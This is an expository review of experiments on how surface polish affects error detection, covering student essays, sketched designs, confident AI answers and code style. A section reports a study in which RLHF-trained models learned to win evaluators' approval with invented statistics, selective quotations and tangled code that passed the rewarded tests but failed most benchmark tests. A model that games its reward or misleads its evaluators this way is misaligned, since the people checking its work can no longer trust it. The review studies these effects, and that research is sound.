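Markers penalised surface errors even when they were supposed to judge only the content, as they were in seven of the ten comparisons on spelling and grammar. In one of these experiments (Marshall and Powers, 1969), 70 trainee teachers graded for content. Graham and colleagues calculated that misspelling 5% of the words lowered the mark by 0.32 standard deviations, poor handwriting by 0.38, and 18 grammar errors by 1.

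Rough versions don't always get lower marks. Chase (1968) compared a correctly spelled essay with a copy that had 13% of its words misspelled, and the misspelled copy scored no lower. This was the only one of the five spelling experiments to use a college student's writing. Poor handwriting also lowered college students' marks much less than schoolchildren's, by 0.39 standard deviations compared with 1.03. Markers may expect adults to have bad handwriting.

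The pooled averages also rest on fewer documents than they seem to. Many experiments used versions of a single essay, and Graham and colleagues counted the markers, not the essays, as the sample. They also left out five relevant papers that lacked the necessary statistics. Researchers who find no effect often report fewer statistics, so the true averages may be somewhat smaller.

Readers may also let an essay's surface affect their opinion of its author. In *Modeling Student Evaluations of Writing and Authors*, college students' ratings of the writing and of the writer tended to go together, as if they had formed one overall impression. The students also reacted more to lower-level errors than to higher-level ones.

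These results are good evidence for a halo effect, but they concern marks, not missed errors. Suppose exam marks have a standard deviation of 10 points and the pass mark is 50. An essay with a faulty argument and many grammar errors gets 47. With the grammar corrected, it might get about 53 and pass. The marker could have written "this doesn't follow" beside the faulty argument both times. The polish would then have led to a wrong pass without making the marker miss the error.

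### Typed essays and visible errors

Markers gave typed copies of essays lower marks than handwritten ones, even though type looks more finished. One reason seems to be that they could see more of the mistakes in type. Russell and Tao (2004), in *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, had two readers mark every error they noticed in 30 essays by 13- and 14-year-olds. Each reader saw half of the essays in handwriting and half in type, with all the original errors kept.

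The readers marked 8.2 spelling errors per essay in the typed copies and 4.7 in the handwritten ones, so they missed or excused more than 40% of the misspellings in handwriting that they marked in type. They marked 1.06 confusing phrases or sentences per typed essay and 0.25 per handwritten one. A confusing sentence is closer to a substantive error than a misspelling is, so the tidier page seems to have made readers more critical of what the text said. They marked slightly fewer awkward transitions in the typed copies, but that difference could be chance. There were only two readers, so the whole result could reflect their personal habits. There was no answer key, so some of the sentences they marked as confusing may have been fine.

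Interviews with the essay markers suggested another reason. They saw typed text as final and took its mistakes as a sign of careless proofreading, but assumed that a child writing by hand would have fixed the same mistakes with more time. Some also felt closer to a writer whose handwriting they could see. The researchers who compared typewritten and typeset text proposed the opposite, that readers are stricter with a text that looks provisional. Both could be right, because a proofreader expects to change a provisional text, while a teacher grading a child may forgive its mistakes.

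In a follow-up, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) used 60 other essays to test whether the penalty depended on the errors or on the look of the page. They prepared each essay in four formats, and eight markers scored the essays for content and correct English. Each figure below is the sum of two markers' scores.

| Format | Content (out of 12) | English (out of 8) | Total (out of 20) |
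|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 8.85 | 6.45 | 15.30 |
| Typed | 8.03 | 5.98 | 14.02 |
| Typed, spelling corrected | 8.37 | 6.47 | 14.83 |
| Typed in a font like handwriting | 9.10 | 6.65 | 15.75 |

Correcting the spelling raised the total by 0.8 points, mostly through the score for correct English, where the marking scheme tells markers to consider spelling. The content score rose by only about a fifth of a standard deviation. This halo effect is smaller than the older experiments suggest, perhaps because these markers had three hours of training and a separate scale for language. The handwriting font raised the total by 1.7 points with the wording unchanged, about twice the gain from correcting every misspelling.

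Russell and Tao then gave four new markers extra training on the effect. The markers reviewed earlier research, scored the same essays in both formats and compared the results, and were advised to keep a mental count of mechanical errors. They gave the handwritten essays an average of 15.07 and the typed ones 15.22, so the penalty for typing disappeared. Four markers is a small group, and the study measured marks rather than missed errors. But unlike Atlassian's figures for its label, these results measure the outcome that the intervention was meant to change.

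### Sketches and finished designs

Designers have long complained about showing polished work too early. Yeung, Plimmer and colleagues (2008), in *Effect of Fidelity in Diagram Presentation*, cite a 1992 account by Wong, a designer. When she showed people a formal working prototype, she wanted opinions on the overall design but got comments on colours and fonts. She began turning her computer prototypes back into paper sketches to get the feedback she needed.

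Schumann, Strothotte and colleagues (1996), in *Assessing the Effect of Non-Photorealistic Rendered Images in CAD*, gave a questionnaire to about 150 architects and architecture students in Germany, and 54 returned it. The questionnaire showed one building as a pencil-like sketch, an exact line drawing and a shaded image, all generated by computer from the same model. Among the about 36 people who regularly used design software, 69% said they would draw changes directly on the sketch, but only 33% on the shaded image. About half would show a client the sketch as a first draft, and 8% would use it for the final presentation.

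This suggests that a rough look encourages changes. It doesn't show that architects would find more faults in a sketch, because the researchers planted no faults in the building and the architects only said what they would do. The architects also found the exact line drawing easier to understand than the sketch, which might make errors easier to spot. The researchers had written the sketching software themselves, and the architects who replied may have been those who liked sketches.

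Yeung and colleagues made five web forms of equal size and put 22 functional errors in each, such as the wrong type of input box for the information requested. Software then tidied the hand-drawn forms in steps by straightening the lines, aligning the boxes and replacing the handwriting with more formal fonts. Each of 30 students reviewed one form as a paper sketch and four on a tablet computer, each with a different level of finish. They had up to 12 minutes per form to make any changes that would improve it.

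The students corrected fewer of the planted errors in the more finished versions. The effect was large (partial η² = 0.50, meaning that format accounted for half of the variation in corrections after stable differences between students were removed). The fall was gradual, with no significant differences between neighbouring levels of finish on the tablet. Yet the students' preferences were nearly the reverse of their performance. Of the 30 students, 17 liked the most finished version best, and 20 liked the hand-drawn version on the tablet least.

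This is stronger evidence than Atlassian's because each of the five documents had 22 errors, the changes in finish left the content alone, and every student worked at every level of finish. But the students could correct an error only by drawing on the design, so the count depends on their willingness to change it as well as on what they noticed. The sketch on paper and the sketch on the tablet had the same finish, but students corrected 2.4 more errors on paper, or 11% of the 22. Pen and paper may just have been easier to use, since none of them had worked on a tablet computer before the experiment's training session, and they probably didn't see the errors any better on paper. A neat, aligned form may also discourage people from correcting errors they notice, because a scrawled change spoils it.

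Students also made more changes overall to the rougher designs. They made 3.6 more changes to the paper sketch than to the tablet sketch, and about a quarter of these extra changes went against good design practice. Some of the benefit of roughness may therefore come from a greater readiness to make changes, whether or not they are improvements.

Yeung and colleagues describe two earlier experiments with conflicting results. In one, Plimmer and Apperley had people review designs in either a sketched or a formal version. The reviewers made more substantive changes to the sketched designs but thought they had made more to the formal ones, because they had spent more time tidying those. Atlassian's reviewers may also have spent some of their time on the polished proposal's wording and layout, which could help explain why they took longer over it and reported fewer flaws.

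Walker and colleagues (2002) compared rough and finished designs, on paper and on a computer, and found no difference in how many usability problems people identified. Both the rough and finished computer versions were interactive, so people could try them. Someone who clicks a button and gets no response will notice the fault however neat the button is. A reviewer can't try out a written plan, but could ask what an employee with a broken laptop would do on the day the site opens, and would find that the plan includes no step for telling employees that the site exists.

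## Confident and fluent wording in AI answers

Chatbots rarely misspell words, so researchers who study how people check AI answers have mostly varied how certain the answers sound. Certainty is only partly a matter of polish, because removing a hedge can change the claim, as it did in the student essay on self-driving cars. The best-known experiments don't keep the errors the same when they change the tone, though some newer ones come close.

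### Assertive and cautious answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and give how-to instructions. Some prompts also told the model to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", while others told it to be cautious and uncertain, to use simple language or to use complex language. The rest had no extra instruction. Crowdworkers, paid online, saw the answers but not the instructions. One group rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive and complex the answers were. Together they made 7,200 annotations, including quality checks, on 1,500 answers.

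The instructions might also have changed how many mistakes the models made. The three researchers therefore checked 300 answers for each type of error and used their own counts as the standard for comparison. The table shows the share of answers in which each group reported a factual error.

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers | Researchers | Crowdworkers' figure as a share of the researchers'* |
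|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 20% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 24% |

*Calculated from the two columns before it.

The researchers found factual errors about twice as often in assertive answers as in cautious ones, but crowdworkers reported them less than a third as often. The pattern was similar for answers that misrepresented the request, such as a summary that changed what the article said. Complex language had no significant effect on how many factual errors the crowdworkers reported.

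The models wrote a new answer for each instruction, so the errors differed between conditions. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and contained fewer claims that could be wrong, so crowdworkers may have checked them better because there was less to check. The cautious instruction also raised the share of requests the models refused from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of the main analysis, so the remaining cautious answers may be to easier requests.

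The researchers' own counts are also small. The 300 answers were split among five conditions, which leaves about 60 each, or fewer without the refusals. The gap between 12.5% and 24.6% is therefore roughly 6 faulty answers against 14, which could be chance. The crowdworkers' under-reporting is much harder to explain by chance, since it appears in all five conditions.

The last column isn't a detection rate, because the crowdworkers may not have flagged the same answers as the researchers. Someone who reads "I don't know much about making sloe gin" may mark the answer as wrong without finding a false statement in it. If that happened often, the apparent vigilance towards cautious answers was partly a higher rate of false alarms.

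The crowdworkers had little time to check facts. They were told to look up claims on Wikipedia or Google and to check each answer for seven kinds of error. They earned £0.60 for a pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies less than three minutes per pair. Tone probably affects people's judgments more when they don't have time to look anything up.

An earlier experiment in the same paper found a halo effect. The researchers sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different request. The crowdworkers rightly marked these answers as irrelevant, but they also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither fault depends on the request.

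Crowdworkers also gave higher quality ratings to answers that sounded more assertive (a correlation of 0.68). But the assertiveness rating was for how "assertive and persuasive" an answer was, so a good answer may have scored higher for assertiveness just because it convinced people.

### False facts and bad grammar

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, compared planted factual errors with planted language errors. They had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, write six kinds of answer to 40 general questions, each in versions of about 100 and 50 words. One kind was correct, and three contained one minor factual error, several minor ones or several major ones. The other two had correct facts but the spelling or grammar mistakes of someone learning English. The researchers checked the answers and edited those that lacked the intended errors.

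Judges saw two answers side by side and chose the better one or declared a tie. A group of 377 crowdworkers judged all 5,280 pairings. Twenty "experts" judged 200 of them. The experts had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but no particular knowledge of the topics.

Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, a system invented for ranking chess players. Each kind of answer is a player with a rating of about 1000 at the start. The ratings of two players, A and B, predict A's expected score, which is its share of wins if a tie counts as half a win:

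expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

After each comparison, A's rating changes by 32 times the difference between its actual and expected score. If two players with equal ratings meet, the winner gains 16 points. Beating a much stronger opponent earns almost 32 points, and beating a much weaker one earns almost none. The table gives the final ratings for the 100-word answers.

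| Answer | Crowdworkers | Experts | GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 | 1415 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 | 1213 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 | 861 |
| Correct, with bad grammar | 1015 | 1108 | 771 |

Wu and Aji's main finding is that judges rate answers with factual errors above answers that are ungrammatical or too short. For grammar, the crowdworkers' ratings barely support this, at 1025 for answers with several major errors and 1015 for correct but ungrammatical ones. A 10-point lead gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−10/400)), or about 51%, so the crowdworkers had almost no preference between the two. They also rated correct answers with spelling mistakes slightly above those with major factual errors.

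The experts ranked the two answers the other way, rating the one with major errors 892 and the ungrammatical one 1108. These ratings imply that the ungrammatical answer would win about 78% of the time. Each expert rating is based on only about 33 comparisons and could be off by 100 points or so, but a 216-point gap is hard to dismiss. The headline fits GPT-4 better, since its ratings imply that it would prefer the answer with major errors about 63% of the time.

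The crowdworkers' ratings show indifference more than a preference for good grammar. Even the correct answers would beat those with several major errors only 59% of the time. Some of the errors were absurd, such as a recommendation to treat stress with ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Crowdworkers had to wait only 20 seconds before submitting a choice, but reading two 100-word answers takes more than twice that. Many of them may not have read the answers closely enough for either facts or grammar to matter.

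Short length lowered the crowdworkers' scores more than several major errors did. The correct 50-word answers scored 970, 121 points below the long correct ones, while several major errors lowered the score by only 66 points. A tool that expands rough notes could therefore make a draft look better to hurried readers even if it also adds mistakes.

Wu and Aji then asked judges to rate accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. This should help if the problem is a halo effect, but it is of little use if reviewers don't check the claims. It helped GPT-4, which now rated the ungrammatical answers well above those with major errors on accuracy (1018 to 794). It didn't clearly help the crowdworkers, who rated answers with several minor errors as more accurate than answers with one (1036 to 1026), and short answers with major errors as almost as accurate as short correct answers (955 to 963).

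### Training a model to win approval

If people prefer answers that sound right, a model trained on their preferences may get better at sounding right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of this training, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and developers adjust the first model to get high predicted ratings. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, which had gone through RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models with equally good answers. However, the models came from different companies and also differed in other ways.

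*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared the same model before and after training. In the reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Experienced readers, 35 in all, had three minutes to judge each answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a program to solve a problem. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run the code.

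The table shows the evaluators' error rate, which counts both wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected, and the share of wrong answers they accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated that share using only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and what the training rewarded | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong acceptances | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
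| Reading, predicted ratings of arguments in this task | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, passing two simple tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% | 14.3 points |

Wen and colleagues summarise the rises in wrong acceptances as "24.1%" and "18.3%", but these are percentage points. In relative terms, wrong acceptances rose by about 60% in both cases.

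The training hardly improved the models' accuracy. If accuracy is treated as constant, the figures show whether the extra approvals went to right or wrong answers. In programming, approval and the evaluators' error rate both rose by about 14 points, which would mean that nearly all the extra approvals went to wrong programs. In the first reading test, the same calculation gives about 11 points more approval for wrong answers and 5 points less for right ones. The evaluators therefore seem to have become worse at telling right from wrong, not just more lenient.

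Little of this was polish. The reading questions had only two options, so a model that was wrong both before and after training defended the same wrong option each time, and only its argument changed. Before training, the model cited irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one option and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it defended one option throughout, using invented statistics or carefully chosen quotations. An invented statistic is a substantive error, so the later arguments contained different mistakes as well as smoother sentences. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether the wording had an effect of its own, which they could have done by rewriting the later arguments in the old style with the same evidence.

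In programming, the model's faulty programs had fewer helper functions (small named blocks that each do one job) and more tangled logic after training. The evaluators found them hard to follow and relied on running tests, which the programs often passed. In one case, the program written after training passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests, against 58.3% for the earlier one, but it passed every test the evaluator wrote. The earlier program was easier to read, and its mistake was easy to find. If anything, this suggests that tidy code helps reviewers.

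The training could teach this because Wen and colleagues, who had too few human ratings of programs, rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. Evaluators in a pilot study had written 2.4 simple tests per program on average, so the reward roughly matched the check the model's programs would face. The evaluators also worked at least as hard on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

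In a further experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead of for looking correct. Accuracy improved, and evaluators' wrong acceptances rose much less. So further training alone probably doesn't explain why the evaluators were misled.

The time limits probably enlarged the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The evaluators had three minutes, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. A manager with an afternoon to check a plan against its sources might resist such arguments much better.

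### Changing the tone but keeping the error

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) is closer to a test of wording alone. Participants read an AI's step-by-step explanations, which had been edited to vary their tone, and judged whether the reasoning contained an error. A confident tone cut the odds of noticing an error by about 39% (a 0.49 drop in log-odds). If 60% of people would otherwise notice an error, about 48% would notice it in the confident version.

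The effect was largest when the explanation left something out, which is also the kind of flaw in Atlassian's IT proposal. Confident wording didn't change how much people agreed with the answer or said they trusted it, which doesn't fit a simple halo effect. So a company that surveyed its staff about their trust in an AI tool might not notice that they were catching fewer mistakes.

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle game in which a person describes a piece and an AI picks it out and places it. The participants, who usually couldn't see the board, read the AI's message and said whether they would accept the move. The errors were again the same in every version, and only the message or the view of the board changed. About a third of the moves were correct, so the study could also detect false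 alarms.

For the d′ and c values in the table, any response other than accepting the move is a hit if the move was wrong and a false alarm if it was correct.

| What participants saw | Wrong moves accepted | Correct moves accepted | d′* | c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original message | 78% | 79% | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Description, with doubt on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% | 0.98 | 0.14 |
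| Description, with doubt where the AI reported being unsure | 50% | 60% | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 30% | 65% | 0.90 | −0.07 |

*Calculated from the average acceptance rates, so only approximate.

With the original message, participants couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. A message that described the piece and was about five words longer cut wrong acceptances by 21 points, although participants rated the AI's confidence at about 86 out of 100 in both cases. The description gave them something to compare with the instruction. Reviewers may therefore benefit more from precise claims than from less confident wording.

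The hedges helped most when they appeared only on wrong moves. But the researchers had to know the right answers to place them there, so these hedges were accurate warnings as well as a humbler tone. In the fourth row, the hedges depended on the AI's reported uncertainty, which identified wrong moves no better than chance in this experiment. Compared with the description alone, these hedges reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 7 points and of correct moves by about 18. They lowered c, so participants objected more readily, but they also lowered d′. Asking an AI tool to sound more cautious throughout a draft could likewise lead reviewers to object to more correct passages while catching few extra errors.

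The participants only said how they would respond to recorded moves and did not play the game themselves. A wrong puzzle piece is also much easier to describe than a flaw in a business plan.

### Newer models and newer experiments

Recent models still usually state their mistakes without a hedge. In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) put 142 factual questions to five open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Each question had a complete version and a version with a key detail missing. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge, ranging from 60.8% for Gemma 4 31B to 82.5% for Nemotron 3 Super. Hedges were more common in wrong answers (24.7%) than in right ones (11.1%), but they were a poor guide. A reader who relied on the wording to tell a wrong answer from a right one would succeed 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

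Only 2.1% of the wrong answers used words such as "definitely". Most were plain statements or had a mild qualifier such as "generally". The assertive wording that Hosking and colleagues asked for was therefore more extreme than what people usually see, so their answers with no tone instruction are the better comparison. In those answers, crowdworkers still reported only about a fifth as many factual errors as the researchers did. Sadi and colleagues told the models to answer concisely and gave them little or no time to reason, which may have discouraged hedges.

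Commercial models also rarely express doubt. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed puzzle instructions to three OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%. Generic hedges appeared in less than 1% of each model's responses. Expressions of doubt did not increase steadily from older to newer models.

How much wording affects readers is less certain. In *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people judged chatbot answers about gardening, maths and medicine that came with signs of high or low confidence, such as a percentage or a label. High confidence made answers seem more accurate, but the difference explained less than 1% of the variation in judgements (partial η² = 0.007), and the effect on trust was even smaller. Most of these signs sat beside the text, and people may react differently to confidence expressed in the sentences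 themselves. This result is also about how accurate answers seemed, and *Critical or Compliant?* found that people can detect fewer errors while such opinions stay the same.

Confidence can also make people resist an AI's judgement. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), an AI classed statements as truthful or deceptive. When its accuracy was low, the average gap between people's judgements and its verdict of "deceptive" grew from about 6 points when it sounded indecisive to 40 when it was very confident. When its accuracy was high, the gap grew from 8 to 26. Part of this growth is arithmetic, because someone who ignores the AI and stays near the middle of the scale will be further from an extreme verdict. But the gap was larger for accusations than for equally confident verdicts of "truthful" (40 points compared with 23 when accuracy was low), which suggests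 that people resist a confident claim more when it accuses someone.

Some people who seem to resist an AI's argument may have misread it. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), people who misunderstood which side an AI message took were much more likely to shift their views away from that side.

Like Wen and colleagues' study, a newer experiment found that wrong arguments can persuade people. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants answered questions and then discussed some of them with an AI adviser for an average of 1.2 minutes. On the last questions discussed, their average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but they were right only 47% of the time, about the same as before. The adviser argued for an assigned position, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of tone. It also doesn't compare a model before and after training,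 so it can't show whether today's much larger models become more misleading when companies train them on approval, as Wen and colleagues' small models did.

*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who rated chatbot answers over three rounds relied more on form and fluency as the tasks became denser. This fits the idea that reviewers rely more on wording when answers are harder to check. But the tasks and rating forms changed between rounds, and the answers didn't contain a fixed set of errors, so the shift could also come from the new forms or from fatigue.

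## Code style, comments and layout

Code should be a good place to study polish, because researchers can restyle a program and run the same tests on both versions to confirm that they behave identically, bugs included. With a prose answer, changing the tone often changes the claims as well. Restyling code can still change the information in its names and comments, for example by calling a delay in milliseconds `delay_seconds`.

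### What polish means in a program

Most of what makes code pleasant to read doesn't affect how it runs. In Java, a widely used programming language, a program runs the same if the programmer indents its lines, renames a variable from `x` to `failedLogins`, or adds a comment (a note for human readers). But people rely on all of these. Indentation shows which lines belong to which condition, and a good name saves the reader from working out what a number means. Regular structure, where similar steps look alike, can make an odd step easier to notice.

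Suppose the company in the IT example wants its self-help website to lock an account on the fifth failed login. A developer submits this function, written in Python:

```python
def should_lock_account(failed_logins):
    # Lock the account on the fifth failed login.
    return failed_logins > 5
```

The name and the comment correctly describe what the company wants, but the condition is wrong. Five is not greater than five, so the account stays open until the sixth failure. The developer should have written `>= 5`. Here is a rougher version with the same bug:

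```python
def chk(n):
  return n>5
```

A reviewer who sees only the rough version can't find the bug, because nothing in it shows whether the limit should be five or six. The comment in the first version gives the reviewer something to compare with the code, much as a precise description of a puzzle piece helped people reject wrong moves in the experiment by Poelitz and colleagues. But a reviewer who reads the comment first may think they already know what the function does, see a 5 in the next line and move on, having compared the two too roughly to notice the mismatch, as happens with the Moses question.

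An experimenter who deletes the comment therefore removes a claim as well as some polish. Rewriting the comment can do more damage. An AI tool that wrote a new one from the code might produce "Lock the account after more than five failed logins". The comment would then match the code, and only someone who knew the company's rule could find the error.

Unlike reviewers of prose, code reviewers can check a draft by running it. Anyone who tries the function with five failed logins will see that it doesn't lock the account, however convincing the comment is, but reviewers have to think of running that test.

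### Indentation and bugs found

The most direct test of code style is Albayrak and Davenport's *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections* (2010). They put six bugs into a Java program of about 100 lines and made four versions. One had no naming or indentation faults, one had ten naming faults, one had ten indentation faults, and one had six naming and four indentation faults. The naming faults were meaningless names and names that broke the usual conventions. After a lecture on checklist inspection, each of 88 first-year students inspected one version with a checklist. The students had two semesters of programming experience but had never inspected code.

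| Version | Students | Bugs found (of 6) | Detection rate* | False alarms per student | Real bugs as a share of bugs and false alarms* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 23 | 2.22 | 37% | 5.61 | 28% |
| Bad names | 22 | 2.32 | 39% | 4.73 | 33% |
| Bad indentation | 19 | 1.79 | 30% | 4.74 | 27% |
| Both | 24 | 1.63 | 27% | 6.96 | 19% |

*Calculated from the averages.

Students found about 25% fewer bugs in the two badly indented versions than in the other two, a drop of about 9 percentage points (p = 0.042). Bad names made no difference. The indentation result goes against the worry that tidy code makes reviewers less careful, so that they miss more errors.

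Bad indentation probably did its harm by making the program's structure harder to follow, rather than just by taking up the students' time and attention with style faults, which they had to report along with the bugs. The version with bad names had as many style faults as the badly indented one, but its readers found as many bugs as readers of the clean version.

False alarms are harder to interpret. They were highest in the version with both kinds of fault and second highest in the clean version. The clean version had no naming or indentation faults, but the checklist told students to look for them, so some of its false alarms may have been imaginary style faults. A study of bugs alone would need to count false reports of bugs separately.

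The evidence that tidy code helps reviewers is also thin. A t-test comparing the published averages for the clean version and the version with both faults gives a p-value of about 0.11 for bugs found, and about the same for false alarms. The result is significant only when the two badly indented versions are pooled. Albayrak and Davenport seated students by course section instead of assigning them entirely at random, so one section may have been stronger than another. They also report no review times, only the number of bugs found per unit of time, which did not differ significantly between versions (p = 0.096).

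The study also used only one program. In *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”*, Chin and Holmes (2026) find no consensus on which features make code easier to understand. Results often conflict, and can do so even when studies use similar methods or data. They attribute this to studies commonly testing small samples of students on short, artificial code, as this one did.

### Names that help and names that mislead

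Albayrak and Davenport found no benefit from good names, but another experiment found one. *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (2022) describes a test in which professional developers looked for a defect in short pieces of C#, a language similar to Java. The variables were named with full words, abbreviations or single letters, and the developers were faster with full words. Because the experiment measured the time they took to find the defect, full words might help reviewers find quite a few more bugs in a ten-minute review but no more when they have as long as they need.

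The two experiments also differ in the kinds of names they used. In Albayrak and Davenport's experiment, the faults included names that only broke a convention, such as a variable starting with a capital letter. Such a name looks untidy but doesn't hide any information, whereas using a single letter in place of a word does.

A name can also mislead readers. Avidan and Feitelson showed programmers functions with either their original variable names or single letters such as a, b and c. According to *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (2021), the researchers concluded that some of the original names were so misleading that meaningless letters were better.

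If a polishing tool renames `n` to `failed_logins` when `n` counts all logins, the new name hides a bug that a reviewer puzzled by `n` might have found.

Familiar code carries a similar risk. *Considerations and Pitfalls* also warns researchers about altering well-known code, because people who recognise it expect the usual behaviour and may miss the change. The warning is about designing experiments, but it suggests that a bug in a very conventional loop could be harder to see than the same bug in an unusual one. Machine-written code is often conventional. *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions with AI versions written from the same descriptions. The AI functions had roughly half the lines and half the branches, and a more uniform style. Fewer branches can mean simpler code or a missing check for an unusual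 case, and it is hard to tell which from a short, tidy function. The study used automatic tools to look for defects, so it doesn't show what human reviewers would miss.

### Trust in readable code

Other researchers have asked programmers how much they trust code, rather than counting the bugs they find. In *Application of the heuristic-systematic model to computer code trustworthiness*, Alarcon, Gamble and colleagues (2017) showed 18 Java classes (self-contained parts of a program) to 53 professional programmers with an average of 13 years' experience. They then repeated the experiment online with 73 people who said they were programmers.

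The researchers made some classes less readable by misusing capital letters, braces, indentation and line breaks. They made some less organised, for example by grouping functions badly or obscuring the order of the steps. A heading gave the source as "Reputable" or "Unknown", which also affected trust. The researchers removed all comments because programmers might otherwise judge the code by the description in its comments. Participants rated each class from 1 (untrustworthy) to 7 (trustworthy) and said whether they would use it.

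| Version of the code | Trust, in person | Trust, online | Review time, in person |
|---|---|---|---|
| High readability | 4.85 | 4.98 | 171 seconds |
| Medium readability | 4.05 | 4.78 | 190 seconds |
| Low readability | 4.11 | 4.76 | 207 seconds |
| High organisation | 4.02 | 4.59 | 191 seconds |
| Medium organisation | 4.49 | 4.93 | 169 seconds |
| Low organisation | 4.50 | 5.00 | 208 seconds |

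In person, programmers trusted the most readable code about 0.8 points more than the less readable versions and spent 36 seconds less on it than on the least readable. Online, the gap in trust shrank to about 0.2 points and the time differences were not significant. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that programmers use coding conventions as a shortcut, quickly trusting code that follows them and looking more closely at code that doesn't.

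If that is right, reviewers should miss more bugs in readable code. But the shorter time could also mean that readable code is quicker to understand, and because the experiment had no seeded errors, we can't tell which explanation is right. In Albayrak and Davenport's study, students found more bugs in well-indented code, so programmers may both trust tidy code more and check it better.

The results for organisation are stranger, since programmers trusted well-organised code the least. Alarcon and colleagues suggest that organisation calls for careful reading rather than a quick glance. A simpler explanation is that programmers may have liked the well-organised classes less for other reasons. Two sources, three levels of readability and three of organisation make 18 combinations, and there were 18 classes, so each combination seems to have had only one class. The online experiment can't settle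 this because it used the same classes with the same changes. One of the changes to organisation was poor handling of runtime errors, which can itself be a bug, so even that comparison mixed polish with substance.

In *Would You Fix This Code for Me?*, Alarcon, Walter and colleagues (2020) had 51 programmers judge fixes to C programs, some with a comment at the top and some without. The comments made no significant difference to how trustworthy the programmers found a fix or whether they would use it. Whether they believed a person or a program had written the fix did matter. This study also measured trust, so a comment could still have changed how many faults the programmers noticed.

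Eye tracking is a more direct measure of how closely people read. In *Effects of Coding Norm Violations on Visual Effort*, Willis, Jessup and colleagues (2024) recorded programmers' eye movements while they judged Java code with the same three kinds of change. The programmers' eyes stopped more often, and for longer, on the altered code. Some of that extra attention went to the style faults themselves, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the programmers checked the code's logic more carefully. Misused capital letters and misused declarations (the lines that introduce variables) drew more attention than the rest of the code.

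### How closely programmers look at Copilot's code

*How Readable is Model-generated Code?* (Al Madi, 2022) used eye tracking to compare AI and human code. Twenty-one computer science students built a text version of the game Minesweeper in Python. Each spent 20 minutes working with GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as the programmer types, and 20 minutes with another person. With the human partner, they spent ten minutes typing (the "driver") and ten minutes watching and commenting (the "navigator").

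Five programmers then rated the readability of 20 pieces of the resulting code without knowing where they came from. On a scale from 0 to 4, the Copilot code averaged 2.1, compared with 2.4 for code the students had typed with a partner and 2.1 for code they had watched a partner type. These differences were not significant. Copilot code also had no more style errors per line than the human code. It scored as more difficult on one automatic measure based on counts of the symbols and names in a program.

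So the code was about equally polished, but the students looked at it less. The 15 students with usable eye-tracking data spent the following average times looking at each token (a name, number or symbol).

| Condition | Time per token | Stops per token |
|---|---|---|
| With Copilot | 585 ms | 2.10 |
| Typing, with a human partner | 696 ms | 2.38 |
| Watching a human partner type | 664 ms | 2.33 |

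The students spent 12% to 16% less time on each token when they worked with Copilot. Al Madi sees this as a possible sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and noticed that some students accepted suggestions with little or no inspection.

There are other explanations. Students produced more code with Copilot, averaging 19 lines against 11 and 15 without it in the same amount of time, so each token would get less attention even if they were just as careful. People also have to look at code as they type it, and they follow it as they watch a partner type, whereas Copilot's suggestions appear all at once.

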